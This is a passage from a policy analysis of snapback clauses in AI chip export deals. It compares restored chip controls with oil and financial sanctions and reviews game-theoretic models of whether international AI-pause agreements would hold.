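The argument about software is stronger. A company that can always get Nvidia chips has no urgent reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's. If it were later cut off, it would lose the chips and need months of engineering to switch. But Beijing can prevent this dependence by decree. According to AsiaOne, it wanted companies that bought H200s to run their models on Chinese processors, which would keep their engineers working with both kinds of chips.

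### How a snapback clause would change the incentive

China is already under export controls, so it has a strong reason to make its own chips with or without an agreement. A deal with a snapback clause would weaken that reason by making imports available. Unconditional sales would weaken it more, because China would worry less about losing access to the imports.

Domestic chips work like insurance against a cut-off, and their extra cost can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. It is half as fast as an H100, so Huawei's compute costs about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's H200 costs about $25,000. Buying 100,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei instead of Nvidia would therefore cost a government $1.5 billion more. A government that expected $5 billion of damage from losing a year's delivery of that size should find the insurance worth buying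 if it put the chance of a cut-off above 30%.

A narrow trigger and a fair procedure could reduce the chance of a cut-off for a recipient that intended to comply. A recipient that planned a breach would expect the cut-off and invest in domestic chips anyway. But inspectors could learn little from heavy spending on domestic chips about whether China was planning a breach, because China was spending heavily long before anyone proposed an agreement.

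Better domestic chips may also strengthen the recipient's bargaining position. Rhodium Group notes that if Washington relaxes its limits whenever Huawei improves, to keep Nvidia competitive, every improvement at Huawei gives China access to better American chips. The supplier has little choice but to relax its limits this way if it wants the penalty to remain effective. McGuire expects Huawei to have its first chip more powerful than the H200 at the end of 2027. After that, losing access to H200s would matter mainly because Huawei could not make enough chips, and the supplier would have to offer something newer.

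A supplier could slow this process by leaving chipmaking equipment and HBM out of the deal. Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, which limit China's ability to make chips, from "transactional" ones, which Washington uses for bargaining. Finished chips are a safer concession than equipment or HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months before American controls took effect, enough to support Huawei's production into 2026. If the HBM controls were temporarily relaxed, a recipient could similarly stockpile enough to last for years after the snapback. But Beijing has pressed for years to reopen the equipment controls, and it might reject a deal that kept its chip industry restricted.

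### Importers without a chip industry

A cut-off would hit the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia much harder. Neither has a domestic AI chip, so all their new computing power comes from abroad. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 GB300 chips the United States planned to sell to the Emirates equalled half of Huawei's production in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that production at about twice McGuire's figure, but the shipment would still be very large for a country of that size.

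China is the obvious replacement supplier, but it has few chips to spare. Replacing 35,000 GB300s, each equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, would take about 160,000 Ascend 950s, more than a tenth of Huawei's 2026 production. Beijing might give up that many chips for one important partner, but it is unlikely to do so for several at once. American officials have also warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate export controls, so a buyer would risk further penalties. If China's HBM production grows as Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes, Huawei could have many more chips to export by 2030.

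Smuggling could add proportionally more to a small importer's chip stock than to China's. One alleged scheme in Epoch AI's database moved about 5,600 H100s, which would barely change China's total. A state with no other chips could use them to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. It would have to hide them, though, which is harder in a country with few data centres.

Some importers make things that the supplier needs. South Korea buys Nvidia's processors but makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in them, and Taiwan fabricates the processors. Restoring controls against either could interrupt the supply of chips to everyone else, so the clause would be hardest to use against them, even though both depend heavily on American designs. The threat of restoring controls is most credible against a country that buys large numbers of chips, makes none, and supplies nothing that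 chipmakers need.

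## Comparison with oil and financial sanctions

Iran came under oil and financial sanctions long before anyone proposed a snapback clause for AI chips, so there are years of data on how well those sanctions keep working over time. The data are an imperfect guide to chip controls because oil sanctions, financial sanctions and chip controls each withhold something different.

Oil sanctions usually stop a state from selling its oil, so the sanctioning country has to make refineries all over the world refuse it. Financial sanctions stop a state from making or receiving payments. Chip controls deny a state an input. The sanctioning country has to control a few sellers, most of them its own companies or its allies', and then stop anyone else from reselling the chips.

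Oil sanctions also do harm sooner than chip controls. *Crude Intentions*, from the House Select Committee on China, puts Iran's projected oil income for 2025 at about $50 billion, nearly 35% of the national budget. A government that loses that much income soon has trouble paying its soldiers and officials. If it instead loses a delivery of 50,000 AI chips, it keeps the roughly $1.25 billion it would have paid for them, and the harm comes later, when its companies cannot train or run the models they had planned.

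Cutting off chips hurts a country less at first than oil or financial sanctions, but it restricts the targeted programme more directly. A government that loses oil revenue can protect a weapons programme by cutting other spending, whereas a government short of chips cannot solve the problem by moving money between budgets unless it finds someone to sell them.

### Iran's oil exports after 2018

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own oil sanctions in stages, with the last exemptions ending a year later. The volumes below, in thousands of barrels a day, come from a US Energy Information Administration (EIA) report to Congress, *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025).

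| Year | All exports | To China | To other countries | Revenue before discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,014 | 597 | 1,417 | $51 billion |
| 2019 | 704 | 303 | 401 | $11 billion |
| 2020 | 370 | 311 | 59 | $5 billion |
| 2021 | 846 | 706 | 140 | $19 billion |
| 2022 | 992 | 834 | 158 | $38 billion |
| 2023 | 1,327 | 1,189 | 138 | $42 billion |
| 2024 | 1,483 | 1,444 | 40 | $43 billion |

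Oil exports fell 82% in two years and then recovered to almost three-quarters of the 2018 level. The pandemic also reduced demand for oil in 2020, so sanctions did not cause the whole drop. Nearly all the figures are estimates from tanker tracking, and the EIA assumes that cargoes with unknown or Southeast Asian destinations went to China.

The recovery came entirely from China. Sales to other countries fell 97% and never recovered, while sales to China more than doubled. Iran's customers before 2018 included South Korea, India, Turkey and Japan, according to EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*. Large refiners in those countries need dollar banking, so Washington could pressure them. The main buyers now are private Chinese refiners with little exposure to the American financial system, according to the energy news site BOE Report. Oil sanctions seem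 to have worked only where they acted as financial sanctions on buyers that had a lot to lose from them.

Later pressure made little difference. Washington renewed its campaign against Iranian oil in 2025, but Iran still delivered 1.38 million barrels a day to China that year, only 7% less than in 2024, according to data from the tracking firm Kpler reported by Iran International. Vortexa's *Iran Crude Situation Report* (2026) estimates that total exports reached about 2.08 million barrels a day in February 2026, slightly above the 2018 average. The UN sanctions had been back for five months by then, but they do not ban oil purchases, so the volumes are weak evidence of how well that snapback worked.

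### Tankers, discounts and blockades

Iran keeps exporting oil by hiding where it comes from. Crews switch off their ships' tracking signals, transfer cargoes from ship to ship at sea and relabel the oil as another country's. According to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows* (2026), an annual EIA report lists 154 vessels associated with the trade and 19 ports in four countries.

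The discount Iran has to offer on its oil roughly measures how hard it is to evade sanctions. EPRINC puts the discount at $2 to $4 a barrel, while the EIA cites press reports from September 2023 of $13 for light crude and $20 for heavy crude. At Iran's 2024 export volume, these discounts would mean a loss of $1 billion to $11 billion a year. Even the largest loss would leave Iran with about three-quarters of its oil revenue.

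Russia has used similar methods on a larger scale. From December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold above $60 a barrel. The cap had a wide reach because Western insurers covered most of the world's tankers. Russia and its traders responded by building up a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners and insurers outside the G7. Energy exports still earned Russia about $120.5 billion in 2024, according to the House Select Committee. The cap was meant to lower Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market, so continued exports don't prove that it failed. But each tanker that switched to other insurers and shippers escaped the main means of enforcing it.

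Force has worked much faster against Iran. The United States and Iran went to war in February 2026, and the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. Washington lifted the blockade under an interim deal in June, and Iranian officials said exports quickly returned to 1.66 million barrels a day. The deal then broke down, and the United States resumed the blockade on 13 July.

Oil already at sea delayed the effect. *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers began to see fewer offers only in late August, after traders had sold the cargoes already on the water. Iran loaded no crude onto tankers in September or October, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026), although 200,000 to 300,000 barrels a day still reached the market through Iraq. The floating stock lasted about four months.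 By November, Kpler found no Iranian oil left on the water, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian attacks in Hormuz, Persian Gulf, Gulf of Oman highest*.

The blockade has hurt other countries too. With attacks on shipping around the Strait of Hormuz near a record high, oil exports from the whole Gulf were only a little above 80% of their pre-war level in November, according to Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026). Bloomberg reported early that month that Iran had made no major concessions, so even an almost complete cut-off does not guarantee that a government will give in.

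### SWIFT, the dollar and frozen reserves

Banks settle international payments by sending each other instructions, mostly through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. SWIFT does not hold money, but a bank without access to it has great difficulty dealing with foreign banks. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, according to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019).

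The cut-off of Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2012 took about six weeks, which was quick by the standards of oil sanctions. An American campaign group wrote to SWIFT on 30 January to demand it. Three days later, a US Senate committee backed a measure that threatened SWIFT with sanctions. The European Union then banned financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT announced on 15 March that it would disconnect them. Reconnecting the banks became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks.

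In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian institutions cut off from SWIFT again, but the European Union, which has legal authority over SWIFT's headquarters, opposed this. SWIFT removed important Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, though it said publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Chip controls might be restored in the same way if a Dutch or Korean supplier feared American penalties more than its own government's displeasure.

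The United States also has power over dollar payments. When two foreign banks settle a dollar payment, the money usually passes through accounts at American banks, where American law applies. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. After penalties of that size, many banks refuse even lawful business with a sanctioned country, because the fees are small and a mistake could be ruinous.

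Banks' caution makes financial sanctions easy to restore and hard to lift. When Washington issued a 60-day waiver for Iranian oil in June 2026, analysts told bne IntelliNews that banking restrictions and the availability of insurance could still deter buyers outside China. A state that accepted limits in return for such a waiver might get much less than it expected. Relief from chip controls is easier to deliver, because a single large manufacturer that wants the sale can provide the promised benefit. But chip companies can be cautious too. Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit rentals to Chinese customers before the American rule required it.

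Freezing reserves is faster still. In 2022 Western governments blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, roughly half the total. They could act immediately because Russia held those assets in their jurisdictions. The closest equivalent in AI is rented compute, which can be cut off because the provider still controls the chips. A delivered chip is more like withdrawn cash, which a freeze can't reach.

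### Chokepoints and chips

Farrell and Newman use the SWIFT case to explain why some kinds of dependence give governments so much power. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else uses. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network for a bargaining advantage.

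A government needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. The United States had both for finance, at least with European help. It had the surveillance powers to watch internet traffic but lacked the institutions to make technology companies cut others off. It also thought an open network served its interests. Oil does not fit this account because international oil markets are so diversified that they "present no single point of control".

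The chip industry has hubs because many steps in its supply chain depend on a single company. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The nuclear goods in Belfield's comparison each have at least six manufacturers. Belfield adds that several of the chip companies have kept near-monopolies and high profit margins despite attempts to compete with them, which suggests that new suppliers will not appear quickly.

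Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. He puts the dollar's share of foreign exchange transactions at nearly 90% and Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at more than 85%. Nvidia's worldwide share overstates American leverage over China, which makes many of its own chips, but it is a better guide to leverage over a state with no chip industry.

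The Bureau of Industry and Security can block a shipment within days, so the United States has the chokepoint effect. It largely lacks the panopticon effect, because nobody sees how a chip is used after the sale. SWIFT, by contrast, keeps a record of the messages it carries, and the US Treasury began subpoenaing those records after the attacks of September 2001. The position for chips is the reverse of the one Farrell and Newman describe for the internet. A registry like the one Belfield proposes would supply some of the missing information about chips.

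Besides the number of suppliers, chip controls and financial sanctions differ in how soon they take effect. A bank needs SWIFT for every payment, so disconnection affects it the same day. A data centre needs Nvidia when it buys its chips and much less afterwards, so restored export controls would mainly restrict new purchases. They could cut off the use of existing chips only if those chips were rented through the cloud or needed a hardware licence to run.

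### Where chips are harder to control than oil

A large crude tanker carries about 2 million barrels, or about 270,000 tonnes. At the EIA's implied 2024 price of about $79 a barrel, the cargo is worth $158 million. The same money would buy about 6,300 H200s at $25,000 each. In eight-chip servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, they would weigh roughly 100 tonnes, which one large cargo plane could carry. Per tonne, the servers are worth more than 2,000 times as much as the oil. A smuggler can therefore spend heavily on false paperwork and roundabout routes and still make a profit.

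Iran also has to keep evading sanctions. Its 2024 exports would fill about 270 such tankers, or five a week, and each one gives someone another chance to intervene. A state that wanted 32,500 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would need to smuggle the equivalent of about five planeloads only once. It could then use the chips for years, whereas a barrel of oil can be used only once. But because chips last, inspectors can also find one and check its serial number years after it was smuggled, while crude oil is refined within weeks.

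A company can use chips without taking delivery of them. A Chinese company, for example, can train a model on chips in Malaysia and download the result without anything passing through Chinese customs. Oil has to be physically delivered to whoever uses it, so oil sanctions need to follow only the cargo, whereas chip controls also have to cover what tenants do inside foreign data centres. The United States attempted this with its rule of November 2026, decades after it had learned to track oil tankers.

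Smuggling is a smaller problem than these comparisons might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up perhaps a third of China's computing power, whereas Iran had restored nearly three-quarters of its oil exports under sanctions by 2024. Iran depended on one very large customer that rejected the sanctions. A state looking for chips has no equivalent supplier, because China, the only large producer outside the American-led supply chain, cannot make enough for itself.

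Past export controls give less reason for optimism. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from that record for today's controls on China. It questions whether today's controls are as powerful as advocates of the chokepoint account believe, and whether the debate has overlooked some of their costs and risks. The Soviet bloc traded relatively little with the West, while China assembles and buys much of the world's electronics, so controlled products can reach it by many more routes.

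### How the effects change over time

States that lose access to a hub look for a way around it. Farrell and Newman describe how Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables before the First World War and Germany responded by developing wireless. They expect modern targets to isolate themselves from networks, build alternatives or find hubs of their own to use in return. China has responded to chip controls in all three ways, and its restrictions on rare earths are the best-known example of the third. Farrell later wrote in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States now has to defend itself against other powers' chokepoints.

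Washington's initial decision in 2018 to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from global supply chains seems to have led Beijing to make a major reassessment of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. The Strategist's *Bookshelf*, a review of Fishman's book on economic warfare, reports his view that chokepoints can weaken over time, and says that restricted access to semiconductors "has only spurred innovation in China". The word "only" goes too far, because although Huawei's designs have improved, its output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

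Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports most in the early years, before Iran had assembled its tanker fleet and its Chinese customers had become used to the trade. Exports were 65% below their 2018 level in the first full year of sanctions, 82% below in the second, 58% in the third and 51% in the fourth. By 2024 they were 26% below.

The sanctions reduced exports more slowly at first than these annual figures imply. The United States gave companies until August and November 2018 to wind down their business with Iran. Iran's oil exports peaked in June at about 2.7 million barrels a day, more than 300,000 above the average for the first four months of the year (EIA, 2018). Buyers may have been stocking up before the deadlines, as Chinese companies may have done with Nvidia's H20.

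A chip cut-off should follow nearly the opposite course, because the recipient still has all its chips at first and falls behind gradually. The penalty should keep growing until domestic production catches up, which will not happen before 2029 on Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. For a country without a chip industry, the penalty could grow indefinitely.

A chip cut-off would seem to achieve almost nothing in its first few months, which is a problem for politicians who want quick results. Chip companies would already be complaining about lost sales. The American restriction on the H20 lasted only four months. A supplier that expected a chip cut-off to work as quickly as the 2012 SWIFT cut-off might well lift it before it had much effect.

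### Which penalty is easiest to restore

The harm that penalties do to the country imposing them is harder to compare than their speed or reach. Keeping Iranian or Russian oil off the market raises the price for everyone, so importers have a reason to want some of it to get through. Refusing to sell chips to one country leaves more for other customers, who are currently short of them. Financial sanctions do the country imposing them little harm at first, but they give banks and governments a reason to build other payment systems. German politicians were discussing one after the 2018 dispute over SWIFT. Farrell and Newman think the greatest danger to American power would come from allies leaving, since allies are best placed to create alternatives.

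Dependence on imported hardware makes restored chip controls easier to enforce than oil sanctions, mainly because there are so few suppliers, but not easier than financial sanctions, which take effect sooner and leave better records. Chip controls and financial sanctions can also work together. Washington could threaten to cut chip brokers and foreign data centres off from dollar payments, as it threatened buyers of Iranian oil. That threat drove away nearly all of Iran's customers outside China. Many companies that trade in Nvidia servers would be vulnerable to a similar threat because they need American banks or suppliers to stay in business.

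The importance of each criterion depends on what the target state plans to do. Storage matters most if the state plans one large training run, and this is the criterion on which chip controls work worst for the sender. The small number of suppliers and the lack of substitutes matter more against a programme that needs new hardware every year.

| Criterion | Oil | Finance | Chips | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
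| Number of suppliers | Many sellers and buyers; one large willing buyer is enough | One main messaging network and one dominant currency | One to three companies at many steps, in five places | Chips are far easier to control than oil, and slightly harder than finance |
| Traceability | Large tankers, but false labels and switched-off signals | A record of most payments | Easy to hide in transit; large sites are visible, but their work is not | Finance is clearly best; chips are harder than oil to follow in transit |
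| Substitutes | China replaced most of the lost customers | Barter and other currencies, at a cost | Too few Chinese chips to replace American ones | Chips give the sender the strongest position, at least until the late 2020s |
| Storage | About four months at sea | Reserves held abroad can be frozen | Years of use from chips already delivered | Chips are the worst for the sender |
| Time to effect | Up to two years by sanctions; about two months by blockade | Immediate for reserves; six weeks for SWIFT in 2012 | Minutes for cloud access; a year or more for chip supply | Finance is fastest, apart from rented compute |
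| Evasion through third countries | Routine, and enough to restore most exports | Possible through banks with little American business | Smuggling and foreign data centres | Chips leak less than oil, but one successful evasion matters more |
| Cost to the sender | Higher world prices; a war risk if it uses force | Small at first, with a gradual loss of users | Lost sales, partly replaced by other buyers | Chips are probably cheaper than oil, before any retaliation |

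## Whether the threat would deter, and what it costs the supplier

Because restored chip controls arrive too late to stop a single large training run, the threat has to persuade a government not to start one. That government would compare what it could gain from a breach with what it expected to lose. The breach does not pay if:

chance of detection × chance that the supplier really restores the controls × value of the access lost > gain from the breach

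The recipient makes all of these estimates itself, so a supplier that fully intends to act gets no benefit if the recipient doubts it.

### A worked case

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a recipient expects to buy 100,000 H200s for $2.5 billion over the next two years and values each doubling of its computing power at $10 billion. Breaching the agreement would gain it $3 billion. Inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting a breach, and if they do, there is a 60% chance that the supplier cuts off deliveries for the full two years, so the overall chance of a cut-off is 48%.

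A recipient that already has 50,000 chips would triple its stock with the new deliveries. Tripling is about 1.58 doublings, worth $15.8 billion. A cut-off would save the recipient the $2.5 billion purchase price, so its net loss would be $13.3 billion. The table shows the same calculation for larger stocks.

| Chips already held | Net loss from a cut-off | Expected loss at 48% | Chance of a cut-off needed to deter |
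|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $13.3 billion | $6.4 billion | 22% |
| 100,000 | $7.5 billion | $3.6 billion | 40% |
| 200,000 | $3.3 billion | $1.6 billion | 90% |
| 400,000 | $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion | More than 100% |

The threat of a cut-off deters a recipient with 50,000 or 100,000 chips. At 200,000 chips, the cut-off would have to be almost certain to deter, and at 400,000 the recipient would lose less from even a guaranteed cut-off than it would gain from the breach. Delivering the promised chips weakens the supplier's threat, since two years of deliveries would take a recipient from 100,000 chips to 200,000.

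The penalty also has to last long enough to deter a breach. Washington lifted its restriction on Nvidia's H20 after four months. If the recipient with 50,000 chips lost only four months of deliveries, it would miss about 16,700 chips, and its net loss would fall from $13.3 billion to about $1.3 billion. A penalty that short would not deter the breach even if it were certain to be imposed.

Some governments may expect to gain much more than $3 billion from a breach. If a government believed that one forbidden AI model would give it a lasting lead over every rival, no realistic supply of chips would be worth as much. In two formal models of governments that think this way, a violator's main fear is that its rival will start racing too.

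### When an agreement between two rivals is stable

Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI development and use flexHEGs (security processors sealed in with the AI chips) to check or enforce the limits. If one bloc secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both race to build the most powerful AI. The race ends either with one bloc winning or in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.

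The model gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and winning the race a value of W. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Breaking the agreement does not pay if:

W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that W is at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. Even in the least favourable case, the agreement is stable as long as the first bloc to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning (1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74).

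Setting W at 1.5 is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it close to 1. The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination, and that governments that weren't worried about catastrophe would not negotiate such an agreement anyway.

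The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning. If W is 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on the defector's chance of winning falls from 74% to 56%. A 33% risk of catastrophe would bring the limit back up to about 75%. Above some level of risk, no chance of winning is high enough to justify defecting. Aarne and Petrie give this level as 1/W, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/W. For W = 1.5, the threshold is therefore a 33% risk of catastrophe, not 67%, so on this point the model is more favourable to an agreement than the paper suggests.

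The assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe, by contrast, raises the limit. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, a state would have less to fear from racing, and the limit would fall from 74% to about 68%.

Fast detection helps because the other bloc can respond before the defector builds a lead, which keeps the defector's chance of winning close to 50%. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. A bloc that secretly learned to bypass the enforcement could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

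The same inequality applies to a state deciding whether to join. If W = 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%. Otherwise the lagging bloc would have to offer concessions that made cooperation more valuable to the leader.

### Why the time to respond gets shorter

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how long two countries could keep up a pause in frontier AI when one is six months behind the other. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader, and that contribution shrinks as the gap closes.

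During the pause neither country improves its AI, but both keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips to work with. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. This leaves the leader less time to notice a breach and respond.

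Gan combines this with a game in which each country either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control of the technology another 4, which they split equally if they race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. After development costs, the values for each country are:

- Both pause: 2.5
- A secret advance that the rival does not answer in time: 3.2
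- Both race: 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.6

A country that breaches the agreement gets a payoff of 1.0 if it is caught in time, because its rival starts racing too, and 3.2 if it escapes detection. With a 32% chance of being caught, its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Monitoring can therefore deter a breach even if it would succeed about two times in three. This would be a poor standard for an agreement that has to prevent a catastrophe, and Gan notes that a lower tolerance for successful breaches would require more monitoring.

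As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to have the same chance of catching a breach in time, which raises the cost of monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With Gan's monitoring costs, enough monitoring stays within that limit only while the follower's catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9.

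| Change to the base example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

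Joint safety research makes the pause less dangerous, so each country has more to lose by ending it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matched research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applying that reduction to the game adds more than six months to the pause.

The dates are only illustrative. Gan chose the national values and monitoring costs as examples, and the results change greatly with the level of danger. In the scenario behind the model, an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing. Its threat is not credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. In that scenario, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the countries gain so little by cooperating that they will not pay for enough monitoring after the first few days.

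### What the models leave out

Neither model includes a supplier that withdraws chips. With a snapback clause, a defector would face lost chip deliveries as well as a resumed race. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, the lost deliveries would lower the defector's chance of winning. Under their assumptions, a bloc with an 80% chance would defect, but it would comply if losing future chips cut that chance to 70%. A bloc with a large stockpile might lose only a percentage point or two.

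Gan comes closer with a simulation that represents hardware restrictions simply, by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. This adds only 1.3 months to the 12 the follower needs to catch up, while halving the rate at which knowledge spreads from the leader adds 2.9. Even 1.3 months would be useful, since one month's delay in responding shortens the supportable period by about four months in the base example. But the simulation slows the follower from the first day of its secret programme, while a snapback would start only after someone had detected the programme.

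Gan also assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate during the pause. If chips were the reward for complying, the agreement would make the recipient's compute grow faster, and the other countries would have less time to respond to a breach. Renting compute to the recipient or capping its total stock would limit this effect.

The models also omit what a supplier would lose by imposing the penalty. Gan includes the expense and danger of restarting AI development, but not lost exports or a trade war. These losses affect how likely a supplier is to restore the controls, which was assumed to be 60% in the worked case.

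### Lost sales and political pressure

The US government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China by May 2026. At $25,000 each, they would bring in about $22 billion for the companies selling them, and the 25% tariff would earn the government about $5.5 billion. If officials restored the controls as a penalty, the companies could probably sell many of the chips elsewhere, but the government could not replace the lost tariff revenue as easily.

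Companies have a strong incentive to argue against a cut-off. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million campaign to sell more chips to China. Sources said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The campaign cost less than 0.05% of the $22 billion in approved sales, so such lobbying is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of success.

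Political pressure can also favour restrictions. In early December 2026, after a scandal at Nvidia, Congress was considering legislation to limit chip sales, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and was due to appear before a Senate committee two days later. A breach discovered that week would probably have met a firm response. But a recipient deciding whether to cheat cannot predict the mood in Washington when inspectors find out, and it may reasonably expect the companies to keep pressing against restrictions after the scandal has faded.

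If these pressures reduced the chance of restored controls from 60% to 30%, the overall chance of a cut-off in the worked case would fall to 24%. The threat would then deter only the recipient with 50,000 chips, by a narrow margin.

### China's rare-earth controls

Retaliation could cost the supplier more than lost sales, and China has already retaliated with rare earths. China mined 61% and refined 91% of the world's main rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

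In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the requirement as retaliation for American chip controls and reports that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. By July, Washington had dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software in return for Chinese licences for rare-earth magnets.

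China went much further in October 2025, adding five more rare earths, some processing technology and equipment, and materials for lithium batteries. For the first time, it also claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as the United States has long done with goods made using American chip technology. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the measures also covered certain industrial diamonds.

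After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule for the same year. Both governments formalised a two-month extension on 9 November 2026, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reports. China's commerce ministry announced its part in a short statement without further details. Each government now has several ways to put pressure on the other:

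| Measure | Held by | Position in December 2026 | How it could take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | In force since April 2025 | Officials delay or refuse licences |
| The wider controls of October 2025 | China | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Beijing lets the suspension expire |
| Separate curbs on critical minerals bound for the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 | Beijing lets the suspension expire |
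| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Washington lets the suspension expire |

The truce therefore works like a snapback clause that each side can use against the other. If neither government renewed its suspension, the Affiliates Rule and China's October controls would return on the same day. Each government renews largely because the other does, so if one restored its controls, the other probably would too.

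This would give Beijing an easy way to retaliate against a chip cut-off. If inspectors found that China had exceeded a training limit and Washington restored its chip controls, Beijing could wait for its next suspension to expire. It could also approve fewer licences under the April rules without any public decision.

Retaliation would hurt American factories before the penalty did much harm to China. A manufacturer without magnets may have to stop production within weeks or months, while Chinese developers could keep using the chips they already have for years. American companies would then ask for an end to the dispute while the penalty was still weak. European governments might join them, even if they had no part in the decision, because shortages would hurt European factories too.

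### A test in November 2026

China's response to the American remote-access rule offers some evidence of how each government behaves. The day after Washington announced the rule, China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect two days later. At their summit in Shenzhen that day, both leaders said ties should stay stable, Ng reports.

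A week after the threat, China extended its suspension of the separate curbs on mineral exports to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The suspension would otherwise have ended on 27 November. Washington had therefore tightened chip controls during the truce without immediately losing access to the minerals.

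This is encouraging for a supplier, but it is one case, and Beijing may have been saving its response for the January deadline. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the main issue was what it would take to extend the truce beyond January, and that the leaders might negotiate up to the deadline. The American rule also gave existing data-centre customers 90 days, so China had not yet felt its full effect. The exchange of chip-design software for magnets in 2025 shows that retaliation can work.

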